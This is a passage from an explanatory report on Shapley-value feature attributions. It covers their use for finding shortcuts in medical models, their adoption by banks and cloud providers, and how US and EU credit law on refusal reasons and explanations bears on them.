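The scores could also reflect only what the hospitals had recorded. Anaesthesiologists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the risks they consider before surgery. The records captured both poorly, and neither appeared important in the model's scores. A reader who took those scores as medical knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the two conditions matter little as surgical risks.

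The paper also includes an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists judged recorded operations with and without Prescience. Their score was the AUC, the chance of ranking a case that ends in low oxygen above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Who predicted | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
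| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a lot, but they always saw the prediction and the explanation together, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. When they deviated from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The Allen School's *“Prescience” interpretable machine-learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) announced that doctors using the system could correctly predict a patient's risk nearly 80% of the time. That figure probably comes from the AUC of 0.78, which does not measure the percentage of correct predictions.

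SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026). The models are still largely unused at the bedside.

### Tracing a hospital model's errors

Attributions can also help find faults that appear after a hospital starts using a model. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues used TreeSHAP to divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among its features. Features that reduced the error get negative scores, and features that increased it get positive ones.

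Suppose an operation took 120 minutes. The model predicts 90 minutes without the type of anaesthesia and 110 minutes with it. The squared error falls from 900 to 100, so the feature scores −800. If a wrong entry had instead moved the prediction to 80 minutes, the squared error would have risen to 1,600 and the feature would have scored +700.

The researchers trained a model on one year of records to predict how long hospital procedures would take. They then treated the next three years as if the model were in use, although doctors did not rely on it during that time.

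The researchers first planted a fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the three years. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the scores for room 6 changed sharply. This shows the method can find a fault that a hospital would otherwise miss, at least when the researchers know where to look.

The plots also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced themselves. Soon after the simulated launch, the feature for general anaesthesia began to increase the error for some procedures. The researchers traced this to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, gradually went from reducing the error to increasing it. In this case the records were correct, but new technology and staffing changes had altered how long the condition took to treat.

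This kind of monitoring is only possible once the true outcome is known. It is also poorly suited to finding shortcuts that still work. If the trauma centre's name helps predict low oxygen, it reduces the model's error, so it looks like a good feature until another hospital uses the model.

### Examination notes that gave away the diagnosis

Health records often contain traces of what a doctor has already concluded. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found such traces in the records of 1,121 children at one Indian hospital. Their models had to distinguish between diagnoses of wheeze, bronchitis, bronchopneumonia and upper respiratory infection.

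They expected the written notes to reveal some diagnoses, so they replaced the names of the diagnoses with a neutral marker. They then trained a random forest and ranked its features by their average absolute SHAP scores. The lung examination notes had unusually high scores. When the researchers read those notes, they found phrases such as "wheeze present" and removed the whole field. The earlier replacement should have caught the word "wheeze", so the filter seems to have failed. The best final model was right for 86% of the children held back for testing.

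Reading the notes was enough to show that they contained near-copies of the answer. Whether that makes them a shortcut depends on how a hospital would use the model. A wheeze is a legitimate sign of disease, but a doctor who has just heard one doesn't need a model to report it. If the model is meant to help before the examination, the notes won't exist yet. The researchers had no data from other hospitals, and they write that the models would need testing in a range of clinical settings before any hospital considered using them.

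Doctors' orders pose a similar risk. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) treats antibiotics and laboratory cultures as signs of suspected infection, and lists this as a limitation because doctors sometimes give antibiotics as a precaution or by mistake. A model that learned from such orders might predict a doctor's suspicion instead of the disease, and its warning would come after the doctor had acted. The study does not present this weakness in its data as something that attributions uncovered.

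### From a suspicious score to a proven fault

The successful investigations mostly followed the same procedure. Researchers first had a reason for suspicion, such as poor results at another hospital or a known weakness in the data. They then used attributions to narrow the search to a few features, which gave them a specific hypothesis to check. They settled the question with evidence other than the attributions.

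| Case | What the scores pointed to | What established the cause |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Text markers, corners, diaphragm | For the text, swapping it between images |
| Low oxygen in surgery | Which hospital | Not tested, but consistent with the trauma patients |
| Operating rooms | Room 6 | The researchers had swapped the labels |
| General anaesthesia | A sudden rise in error | The configuration problem in the records |
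| Atrial fibrillation | A gradual rise in error | Changes in how long treatment took |
| Children's lung diseases | Examination notes | Reading the notes |

The right check depends on the claim. Researchers have to inspect a record to show that it is wrong, and they have to change a feature and rerun the model to show that the model relies on it. With Prescience, for example, they could change only the recorded hospital and measure how much the estimated risk changes. To show that this reliance does harm elsewhere, they have to test the model on data from elsewhere.

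Attributions still saved a lot of work. After the software split the notes into words, the children's records had about 1,100 features, and nobody would want to investigate each one by hand.

### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

These cases do not show how often attributions fail. A team that looks at a few heat maps, sees the lungs highlighted and moves on will not report the shortcut it missed. Teams are also unlikely to write up a suspicious score that turned out to be harmless. The COVID-19 researchers also chose models they had strong reasons to distrust, so their success is weak evidence of what a routine check of an ordinary model would find.

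Some shortcuts are hard to show on a heat map because they belong to the whole image. LIME, for example, can't detect a sepia tone by greying out patches. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for differences in two such properties, sharpness and contrast. The researchers trained a separate "detective" network to recognise each property, then checked whether it could tell COVID-19 images from the others in a data set. Both detectives could do so in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method tests the data before anyone trains a model, but it finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought of.

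Shetty and colleagues may have missed a data leak in their study. They describe filling in missing measurements with ordinary averages, but their printed formula uses the average among children with the same diagnosis. If the software followed the formula, each filled-in value gave the model information about the diagnosis it was meant to predict. SHAP would then have shown the model relying on features such as serum bicarbonate, which would look medically sound. The formula may be a misprint, but a reader could not tell from the SHAP scores whether it was.

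Attribution methods can also produce false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that several tended to highlight a tag on an X-ray even when the model did not use it. Researchers can measure such errors in experiments like theirs because they know which models have the shortcut.

Other methods have exposed shortcuts. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks could recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and that pneumonia models often did worse on images from other hospitals. They used tests across hospitals and a different kind of heat map, not Shapley values. To find out whether Shapley-based scores are better at exposing shortcuts, researchers would need a set of medical models, some with shortcuts already known from such tests and some with none. They could then give the models to auditors without telling them which had shortcuts.

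## How companies use attributions

Attributions became routine in companies partly because SHAP is free and can be installed with a one-line command. Kernel SHAP also works with any model, so AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, used it in Autopilot, a product that builds models automatically and may first process the data in complicated ways. AWS thinks SHAP is probably popular because of its strong theoretical basis.

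Convenience probably mattered at least as much. TreeSHAP quickly computes exact scores for boosted trees, the models that financial firms use most. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported uses of AI, followed by transformer-based models with 10%. The XGBoost and LightGBM libraries include TreeSHAP, and the SHAP package draws the plots. LIME has no equivalent of TreeSHAP.

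### What the cloud products calculate

The three largest cloud providers also built attributions into their machine-learning products, as did specialist companies such as Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models.

| Product | Method |
|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | An optimised version of Kernel SHAP |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard | TreeSHAP, applied to a surrogate model |
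| Google's Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients and XRAI, which scores regions of images |
| Fiddler | SHAP, Fiddler's own variant of it, integrated gradients and methods that shuffle or replace features |

AWS describes Clarify's method in *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*. It has accepted no new customers for the product since 30 July 2026. Existing customers can continue to use Clarify, but AWS plans no new features. In *Clarify availability change*, AWS directs users to the free SHAP package, which it calls "the same engine", and offers a ready-made notebook for running it.

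Microsoft's dashboard trains a boosted-tree model to imitate the customer's model on all the data, then explains the imitation with TreeSHAP. Microsoft says this method works for any type of model. It avoids Kernel SHAP's slow sampling, but the scores are exact only for the imitation. If a bank's model gives an applicant 55% and the imitation gives her 60%, the scores explain the 60%. A bank that uses the dashboard should check how closely the two models agree, especially for the applicants whose predictions it wants to explain.

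Google's methods all approximate Shapley values, and customers can make the approximations more precise by increasing the number of steps or sampled paths, which takes more computing time. In *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, Google Cloud warns customers that they can't judge from attributions alone whether a model is fair, unbiased or sound. AWS is more encouraging and lists auditing, meeting regulatory requirements, building trust, debugging and supporting human decisions among the uses of SHAP.

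### Who sees the scores

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and they described what they needed. The other 30 or so described how organisations were already using explanations.

Attributions were the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common type of attribution. Six of the eight selected uses that the paper summarizes involve attributions. Engineers saw the explanations in five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators each saw them in one. The people affected by the predictions did not see the explanations in any of the eight.

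The sample was not random. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field, and about half were academic or non-profit. Fiddler, which sells explanation tools and so has an interest in finding demand for them, interviewed the teams that had none. The interviews are also at least seven years old. They are still useful because they show who saw the explanations and why, which a count of users would not.

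Debugging was the most common use. One company was building software to recognise drivers' facial expressions on video, and its engineers used heat maps based on gradients to check which parts of the face mattered. Their detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could spot this shortcut in individual videos, but they couldn't inspect 100 million frames by eye. Averaging the heat maps didn't help, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. SHAP scores for tables are easier to combine because a column such as income means the same thing for every applicant.

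Financial companies also used attributions to validate models before launch. Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm that explains credit models for lenders. Data scientists train a model to the accuracy they want, then risk analysts stress-test it and review its Shapley values to see whether it uses the features a person would. This review can catch an absurd reason, but it can miss a shortcut that looks sensible, and it may penalize a model for finding a real pattern the analysts didn't know about. The firm had also tried LIME and found that its explanations didn't match human intuition, though that is a poor test of their accuracy.

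Many interviewees wanted to monitor models after launch. One organisation could measure how much each feature's values had changed since training, but wanted to know which of those changes affected the model most. Amazon's tools address this by comparing current attributions with earlier ones. Suppose debts made up a third of the total attribution when a bank launched its model and make up half of it a year later. The software can alert the bank to this change before anyone knows which new borrowers will default, unlike the hospital researchers' method, which divides up the model's error. But the alert can't show whether the model has become less accurate or the bank just has more applicants with large debts.

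Companies probably use attributions for monitoring much less than for debugging. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that only about half of the firms that completed it in full had ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, which can take forms other than monitoring with attributions.

Explanations are also meant for managers. Microsoft wrote in *Public preview* (2021) that its updated explanation dashboards were for business executives as well as data scientists and people who evaluate models. Some executives interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues considered explanations necessary to meet their organisation's principles for AI. A research scientist said senior staff had strongly promoted explanations, but in some organisations these became a formality. Neither source measures how often managers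 read the scores or act on them.

### Why customers rarely see them

Giving attributions to the people affected by a decision was the rarest use. At the lenders served by the credit firm, customer-support staff could use the scores to tell an applicant what had influenced a decision, but the lenders did not yet show applicants the explanations directly.

The staff saw percentages, which the firm calculated from the sizes of the scores. The refused applicant scored +4 for income, −12 for debts and −7 for her time in the job. Without the signs, these add up to 23, so her debts would account for 52% of the decision, her time in the job for 30% and her income for 17%. The percentages don't show how far she was from the bank's cut-off or how the model's output would change if her debts fell, so she can't conclude from them that paying off her debts would get her about halfway to approval.

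Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. The explanations often differed from what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a shortcut, so some organisations had an expert check each one first. Some types of explanation took too long to calculate while a customer waited. Others might have allowed an outsider to recover private information from the model.

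Organisations were interested in giving customers counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would reverse a decision, such as $5,000 more income. These are easier to understand than a list of scores, and they answer the question an applicant is most likely to ask, but it is hard to find a change that the applicant could realistically make. One organisation wanted to use them to help people correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

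Some countries require lenders by law to give reasons for their decisions. The interviews do not show how many lenders base those reasons on attributions.

### How dominant is SHAP?

The best figure for SHAP's use comes from the Bank of England's 2024 survey, which 118 firms answered, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance (an overall ranking of a model's features), at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%.

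It is unclear from the survey report whether the 64% is a share of all firms using AI or only of those using an explanation method. About 48% of all 118 firms used SHAP in the first case, and about 39% in the second. Either figure is high for a single technique. The two leading categories also overlap, because averaging the sizes of SHAP scores over many applicants produces a ranking of features. More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so a firm that used SHAP did not necessarily rely on it alone.

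The survey counted firms rather than models, so a large UK bank, which typically had 39 uses of AI, could report using SHAP even if it used the method to explain only one of them. Explan
ation methods were widely used, but 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the technology, while 34% said they understood it completely. Firms mainly attributed their partial understanding to models bought from other companies.

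The 2026 survey covered 196 firms, 105 of which answered in full. DIGIT reports that 86% used AI and that generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%. The regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and the scope changed. If the shift is real, though, SHAP may apply to a smaller share of AI systems even if it keeps all its users. It suits a loan model with 20 columns far better than a system that summarizes long documents.

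Citation and download counts are weaker evidence of use in companies, and neither shows whether anyone looked at the scores. Citations measure attention from researchers, including those whose many papers criticize SHAP. A company's servers may download the package again each time they rebuild a program, which raises the download count. That count can also miss users, such as a bank that runs SHAP through Clarify without installing the package itself.

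Together, the interviews, the survey and the cloud products suggest that SHAP is the leading method for attributing individual predictions in finance, where firms mostly apply it to tabular data. They are much weaker evidence about other industries.

### The case for readable models

Some researchers think companies should use models that don't need such scores. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that important decisions should come from models people can read, such as a short list of rules, a points system or an additive model with one curve per feature.

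She reasoned that an explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be as complicated as the model itself. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. This argument applies most directly to LIME, whose surrogate imitates the original model. SHAP's scores can divide one prediction exactly, but they still leave out most of what the model does. If the bank used a points system, the refused applicant could see how many points she lost for her debts and work out what would change if she paid some off.

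Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate. She argued that when the features are meaningful, as they are in most tables, the difference is often small or absent, and that developers who can read a model find and correct errors in their data. One of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the commercial tool used in Florida.

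Companies can reply that the difference in accuracy is sometimes real, as it was between boosted trees and linear models on Lundberg and colleagues' medical data. But linear models are only one kind of readable model, and additive models with curves can capture patterns they miss. Even a small difference may matter to a lender, because ranking applicants slightly better could prevent many defaults across a large loan book.

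FT Longitude, a research company, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, sponsored the survey. It didn't measure whether less transparent models had performed better at the executives' banks. Lack of explainability is still among the top-ranked risks in a global survey of AI in finance, however, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

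The other part of the reply is that a good readable model can take more expertise and computing time to build, which Rudin accepted. SHAP fits into the work a company already does. At the credit firm, data scientists trained whatever model they liked and explained it afterwards. SHAP may also be the only option for a model from an outside supplier, because a bank can query such a model but usually can't rebuild it. A third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey came from suppliers.

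Companies can also combine the two approaches. The company that analysed drivers' faces used neural networks to detect closed eyes, yawns and other signs, then fed the results into a simple model that estimated drowsiness. Its engineers could see how the signs led to the estimate, but not how the networks detected the signs.

People can miss faults even in readable models. Some of the data scientists who missed planted problems in Kaur and colleagues' experiment were using an additive model. But an additive model's curves do match its predictions, because the model makes each prediction by adding up values from the curves. A bank can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with an additive model by training one and a less readable model on its older loans, then comparing how well they predict newer ones.

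## What the law asks of explanations

A US bank that refuses an applicant credit must give her the reasons, whether it uses a readable points system or a model made of a thousand decision trees. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues the regulation with an official commentary. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the rules cover all credit, including loans to businesses.

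### What a refusal notice must contain

The bank must either send the applicant its reasons in an adverse action notice or tell her how to request them. It has the same duty when it closes a credit account, worsens an account's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) summarizes the main requirements. The reasons a bank gives for denying credit must be specific and include the principal ones. The bank can't just tell an applicant that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. If the age of her car counted heavily against her, the notice has to list it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If no reason on the bank's standard form matches the real one, ticking the closest box isn't enough.

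The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it doesn't have to include scores. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of reasons either, though the commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

Congress wanted to leave lenders less room to discriminate by making them explain refusals. It also wanted applicants to learn the reasons, so that they could try to improve their finances or correct any wrong information the lender had relied on.

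A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a bank that has used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The bank must still give its own reasons for the decision, because the credit score may have been only part of it.

### From attributions to reasons

A bank that uses a points system can see where an applicant lost points, but a bank that uses a boosted-tree model needs a method such as SHAP to work out what counted against her. The refused applicant scored +4 for income, −12 for debts and −7 for her time in the job. The bank would drop income, because it helped her, and rank the other two by size. It would translate them into standard phrases, which lenders call reason codes, such as "too much existing debt" and "short time in current job".

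The translation can change the order of the reasons even when the attributions stay the same. Suppose a model has separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each has an attribution of −3. Time in the job, at −7, looks like the main reason. If the bank adds the three together under "late mortgage payments", they total −9 and come first.

Regulation B also affects technical choices that the mathematics leaves open. Under the commentary, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. Conditional removal can give credit to a feature the model ignores, so a bank that used it might list a factor that played no part in the decision. Independent removal avoids this error.

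The commentary also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. That is harder to guarantee with SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues built models in which the feature that determines the output has a SHAP score of zero, so a bank that ranked features by score would never list it. The regulation doesn't define the term mathematically, so it is unclear whether a court would consider such a feature a principal reason.

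### How the comparison group changes the reason

Suppose a bank's score is simply a + b, where a and b are the points for two factors. The refused applicant has 40 points for a and 50 for b. Her main reason depends on whom the bank compares her with:

| Comparison group | Average a | Average b | Her gap on a | Her gap on b | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | 55 | −20 | −5 | a |
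| Approved applicants | 65 | 80 | −25 | −30 | b |

Because the model only adds its terms together, these gaps are also her exact SHAP scores with each group as background data. The arithmetic is correct in both rows, which use the same model and applicant.

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons in credit-scoring systems, but doesn't require any particular method. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

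The commentary therefore describes the method in the first row of the table, but not the one in the second, because approved applicants include people far above the pass mark. A bank that used approved applicants would have to show that it still gets similar results.

Suppose the pass mark is 120, and applicants just above it average 62 for a and 60 for b. The refused applicant's gaps are then −22 and −10, so the main reason is a under both of the commentary's methods, and the bank would struggle to defend b. But if the borderline group averages 50 and 72, her gaps are −10 and −22, and the main reason under this method is b, while the other method still gives a. The bank may use either method, so two banks with the same model could send her different main reasons and both follow the commentary.

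A lender that follows the commentary in good faith has legal protection, according to the CFPB's edition (2014), so the choice of background data matters legally as well as technically. The borderline group seems better for an applicant who wants to know what separated her from approval, since the average of all applicants includes many people the bank also refused.

The two methods suit points systems, in which a given level of debt always lowers the score by the same number of points. In a boosted-tree model, the same debts might lower one applicant's score by 12 points and a richer applicant's by 3. SHAP can produce a number for each factor, but that number depends on the value function as well as the comparison group. Without fixed points to compare against, it is also harder to say which results are "substantially similar".

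### The circular and its withdrawal

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use. A lender can't use a model that is too complex for it to identify those reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

A footnote in the circular discusses post hoc explanations in general, without naming SHAP or LIME. According to the footnote, such explanations "approximate models", and lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This description fits LIME's surrogate model well but TreeSHAP less well, because TreeSHAP can divide a prediction exactly among the input features for a chosen value function. A bank using TreeSHAP would still have to show that the resulting ranking of features identifies the factors behind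 the refusal.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular and many other documents, effective 12 May 2025. This removed the bureau's explanation of how the law applies to complex models, but not the statute or the regulation. FinRegLab, a non-profit group that studies financial technology, still told lenders in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (April 2026) that machine-learning models must comply with both credit laws, and that notices must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately.

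The footnote's advice on validation no longer has official backing. But if the reasons must accurately describe the factors the bank considered, the bank still needs some evidence that its explanation method finds those factors.

### Testing explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school tested how well such tools work. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) compared products from seven companies, including Fiddler and Zest AI, with the free tools SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

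Every tool had to explain the same credit models. The researchers built four: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a boosted-tree model and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also contributed models. All the models used a leading credit bureau's records on a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

One test of fidelity, the study's term for faithfulness, used the features a tool had listed as reasons for refusing an applicant. The researchers checked whether other applicants with similar values for those features were also likely to be refused. A feature that is only correlated with the real cause could pass this test, so they also changed the listed features in the applicant's favour and ran the model again. If the tool had chosen well, the predicted risk of default should fall more than it does after similar changes to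 random features, or to features closely correlated with the listed ones.

Some tools passed both tests, even on complex models. Others did no better than the correlated features or even the random ones. The same tools tended to do well or poorly on both simple and complex models, though none was best at every task. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models.

The second kind of test measured consistency, meaning whether different tools identified the same features for the same model. Tools with high fidelity largely agreed, especially once the researchers accounted for correlations. They disagreed more on complex models, often because one tool selected mortgage payments 30 days late and another selected payments 60 days late. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related features.

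This is more encouraging than the widespread disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, and suggests that a bank should compare tools on the broad reasons it will send to applicants. But some of the improvement was inevitable, because broader categories give tools fewer ways to differ. Two tools can also both cite "late mortgage payments" but differ on which late payments mattered, and an applicant may want to know that before she disputes one of them.

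The study is useful because it used real credit data and tested products that lenders can buy. But it can't establish that the reasons in a bank's notices are correct. Nobody knew the true reasons for each prediction, so the researchers could show only that some tools did better than others or better than the comparison features. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a bank's own. The credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of some features, so the researchers couldn't translate those features into the phrases an applicant would read, and the study covers only the first step towards a notice.

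The researchers also asked whether explanations could help make a model fairer. Lenders had traditionally tried to make models fairer by removing the features that contributed most to gaps between groups. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a workshop paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) reported that dropping the few features the tools had flagged did not significantly improve fairness and made the models' predictions much worse.

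Methods that searched automatically for fairer models did better. The research team built one that included the gap between groups in the training objective. Changing the weight on that gap produced a range of models, so a lender could choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Attributions can describe where a disparity comes from without showing how to remove it, perhaps because the remaining features in a credit file carry much of the same information.

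### What bank supervisors expect

Separately from the rules on refusals, bank supervisors want banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The main US guidance was a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, and expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

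SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because both are new and changing quickly. Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance covers a large bank's boosted-tree credit model but not a language model that reads loan applications.

Explanations have a small role in the guidance. A bank checking whether a model's design is sound can sometimes evaluate the theory behind it. For other models, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical, but it doesn't define those measures or name SHAP or LIME. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier withholds the code, in which case a method that needs only inputs and outputs could be useful.

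The guidance is not binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same change for them in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Blattner and colleagues had cited the 1997 guidance when they wrote that developers must be able to show an intuitive, defensible link between each relationship in a credit model and the chance of default.

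In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The title is the term the US government now uses for AI, following a presidential order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank judging how risky a use is may consider many factors, including explainability, the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged, but the OCC warns that an opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain.

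Examiners should focus more on what could go wrong than on how sophisticated a model is. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, gives the OCC's example of a simple AI agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model used internally. By the same reasoning, a readable credit model used to decide thousands of applications could deserve more attention than an opaque one used to sort internal mail. Schroeder notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding.

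Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has focused on bias in lending as well as explanation. In a 2025 speech, he said that decisions using generative AI models must be explainable and replicable, and that developers still struggled with this (Federal Reserve, 2025). On 16 November, in *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), he said the speech was his fourth in a year entirely about AI. Two days later, PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

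An attribution could show that rent history lowered an applicant's estimate, but not whether rent history was a proxy for her race, because that depends on how the two are related among applicants. A notice could therefore list "rental history" accurately and still give her no sign of discrimination.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a more direct right to ask how an automated decision was made. They can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment.

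The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the customer might not understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

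SHAP doesn't provide that information. The refused applicant's −15 for income in the earlier example was the same whether a higher income would have helped her or hurt her. A counterfactual explanation, such as that the bank would have approved her if her debts had been 3,000 lower, fits the court's suggestion better. The ruling doesn't exclude attributions, which could help show which data mattered, but a list of scores alone would probably leave out what the court considered useful.

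Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that they must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the customer may see. A judge or regulator may therefore see far more than the customer.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a significant decision about someone. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so a bank that uses one to decide on a loan would have to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so its effect on lending may be modest.

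Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal covered the sections that define and regulate those systems, but not Article 86, which is in another part of the Act. The right to an explanation would then take effect before the definition it depends on, and a bank could argue that an applicant can't use the right until the definition applies.

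The ruling, Article 86, the US credit statute, Regulation B and its commentary don't mention SHAP or LIME. They all let the lender choose the method. A company that sells SHAP as a way to comply can fairly claim that the law allows it, but not that the law requires it or accepts its scores as accurate.

### Contesting a refusal

An applicant may challenge a refusal by arguing that the bank had the wrong facts about her, and reasons from attributions can help her do this. If the notice lists her debts, she can check her credit file and may find that it still shows a loan she has repaid. When a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the bank must also tell her which company supplied it, as PYMNTS notes, so she knows where to look.

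A list of only harmful factors can also lead her to overlook the error. Her recorded income was 8,000 above average, which scored +4, so the notice doesn't mention income. Suppose her real income is 20,000 higher than the bank's record. In the earlier linear model, every extra 1,000 adds half a percentage point, so the correct figure would raise her estimate from 55% to 65%. If the bank approves anyone above 60%, she was refused the loan because of the mistake, but nothing in the notice would prompt her to check her recorded income.

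She may instead argue that the bank treats people like her unfairly. For that she needs to know how the model treats others, and Günther and colleagues proved that her own scores may reveal little about this. She would need the bank's decisions on other applicants, which a regulator or a court can obtain more easily than she can.

Reasons can also change when an applicant applies again, because a retrained model may switch from one interchangeable feature to another. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns this problem. An applicant who improves one measure of debt may then receive a refusal that lists another. Grouping both measures under "debts" would make the notice more stable but less precise about what to change.

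These results are mathematical and do not come from studies of people who challenged a bank. Researchers could test whether attributions help in practice by giving refused applicants different kinds of notice, including some about decisions with a known error, and counting how many applicants find the error and get the decision corrected.

A bank could already do more for the refused applicant by letting her correct her entries and running the model again. It could also test a few changes she might realistically make, such as paying off one loan, and tell her the results. This takes far fewer runs of the model than Kernel SHAP needs, and the results don't depend on a comparison group. They may no longer hold if the bank changes the model before she reapplies, so the bank would have to tell her how long they are valid.

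## From attributions to behavioural tests: Anchors and CheckList

People often use an explanation of one prediction to guess the next, but LIME doesn't show which other inputs its scores apply to. Suppose a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive score. A reader might expect "not" to push other reviews towards a positive rating too, but in "This movie is not good" it pushes the rating towards negative.

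Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, addressed this problem within months. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed judging explanations by whether people can predict the model's behaviour after reading them. The two measures are coverage, which is how often people think they can predict it, and precision, which is how often they are then right. Over the next six years, Ribeiro moved from explaining predictions to testing models directly.

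### A rule instead of weights

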